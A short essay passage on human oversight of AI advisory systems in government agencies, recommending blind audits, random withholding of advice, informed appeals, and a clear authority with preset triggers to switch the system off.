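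Audits should cover accepted recommendations as well as rejected ones, and the auditor should judge each case before seeing what the system advised. An agency could also withhold the advice in a random 5% of cases, which would measure its influence and give staff some practice in deciding alone. This is easiest to justify where nobody knows whether the advice helps. If the system clearly prevents serious harm, withholding its advice could hurt people.

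The person affected by a decision can often correct facts that no reviewer or auditor would question. To do that, she needs to know that the agency used an AI system and what the system found about her. Whoever hears her appeal should form a view before seeing the system's advice, or the appeal may only repeat the first mistake. Appeals can't replace audits, though, because many people with a good case never appeal.

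Finally, someone needs the authority to switch the system off. A caseworker who rejects a faulty recommendation can't stop the same fault from affecting other people. The agency could decide in advance what would trigger a pause, such as an audit that finds twice the expected error rate, and let someone whose budget doesn't depend on the system make the decision. It also needs enough trained staff to do the work without the system, or that person won't be able to switch it off.
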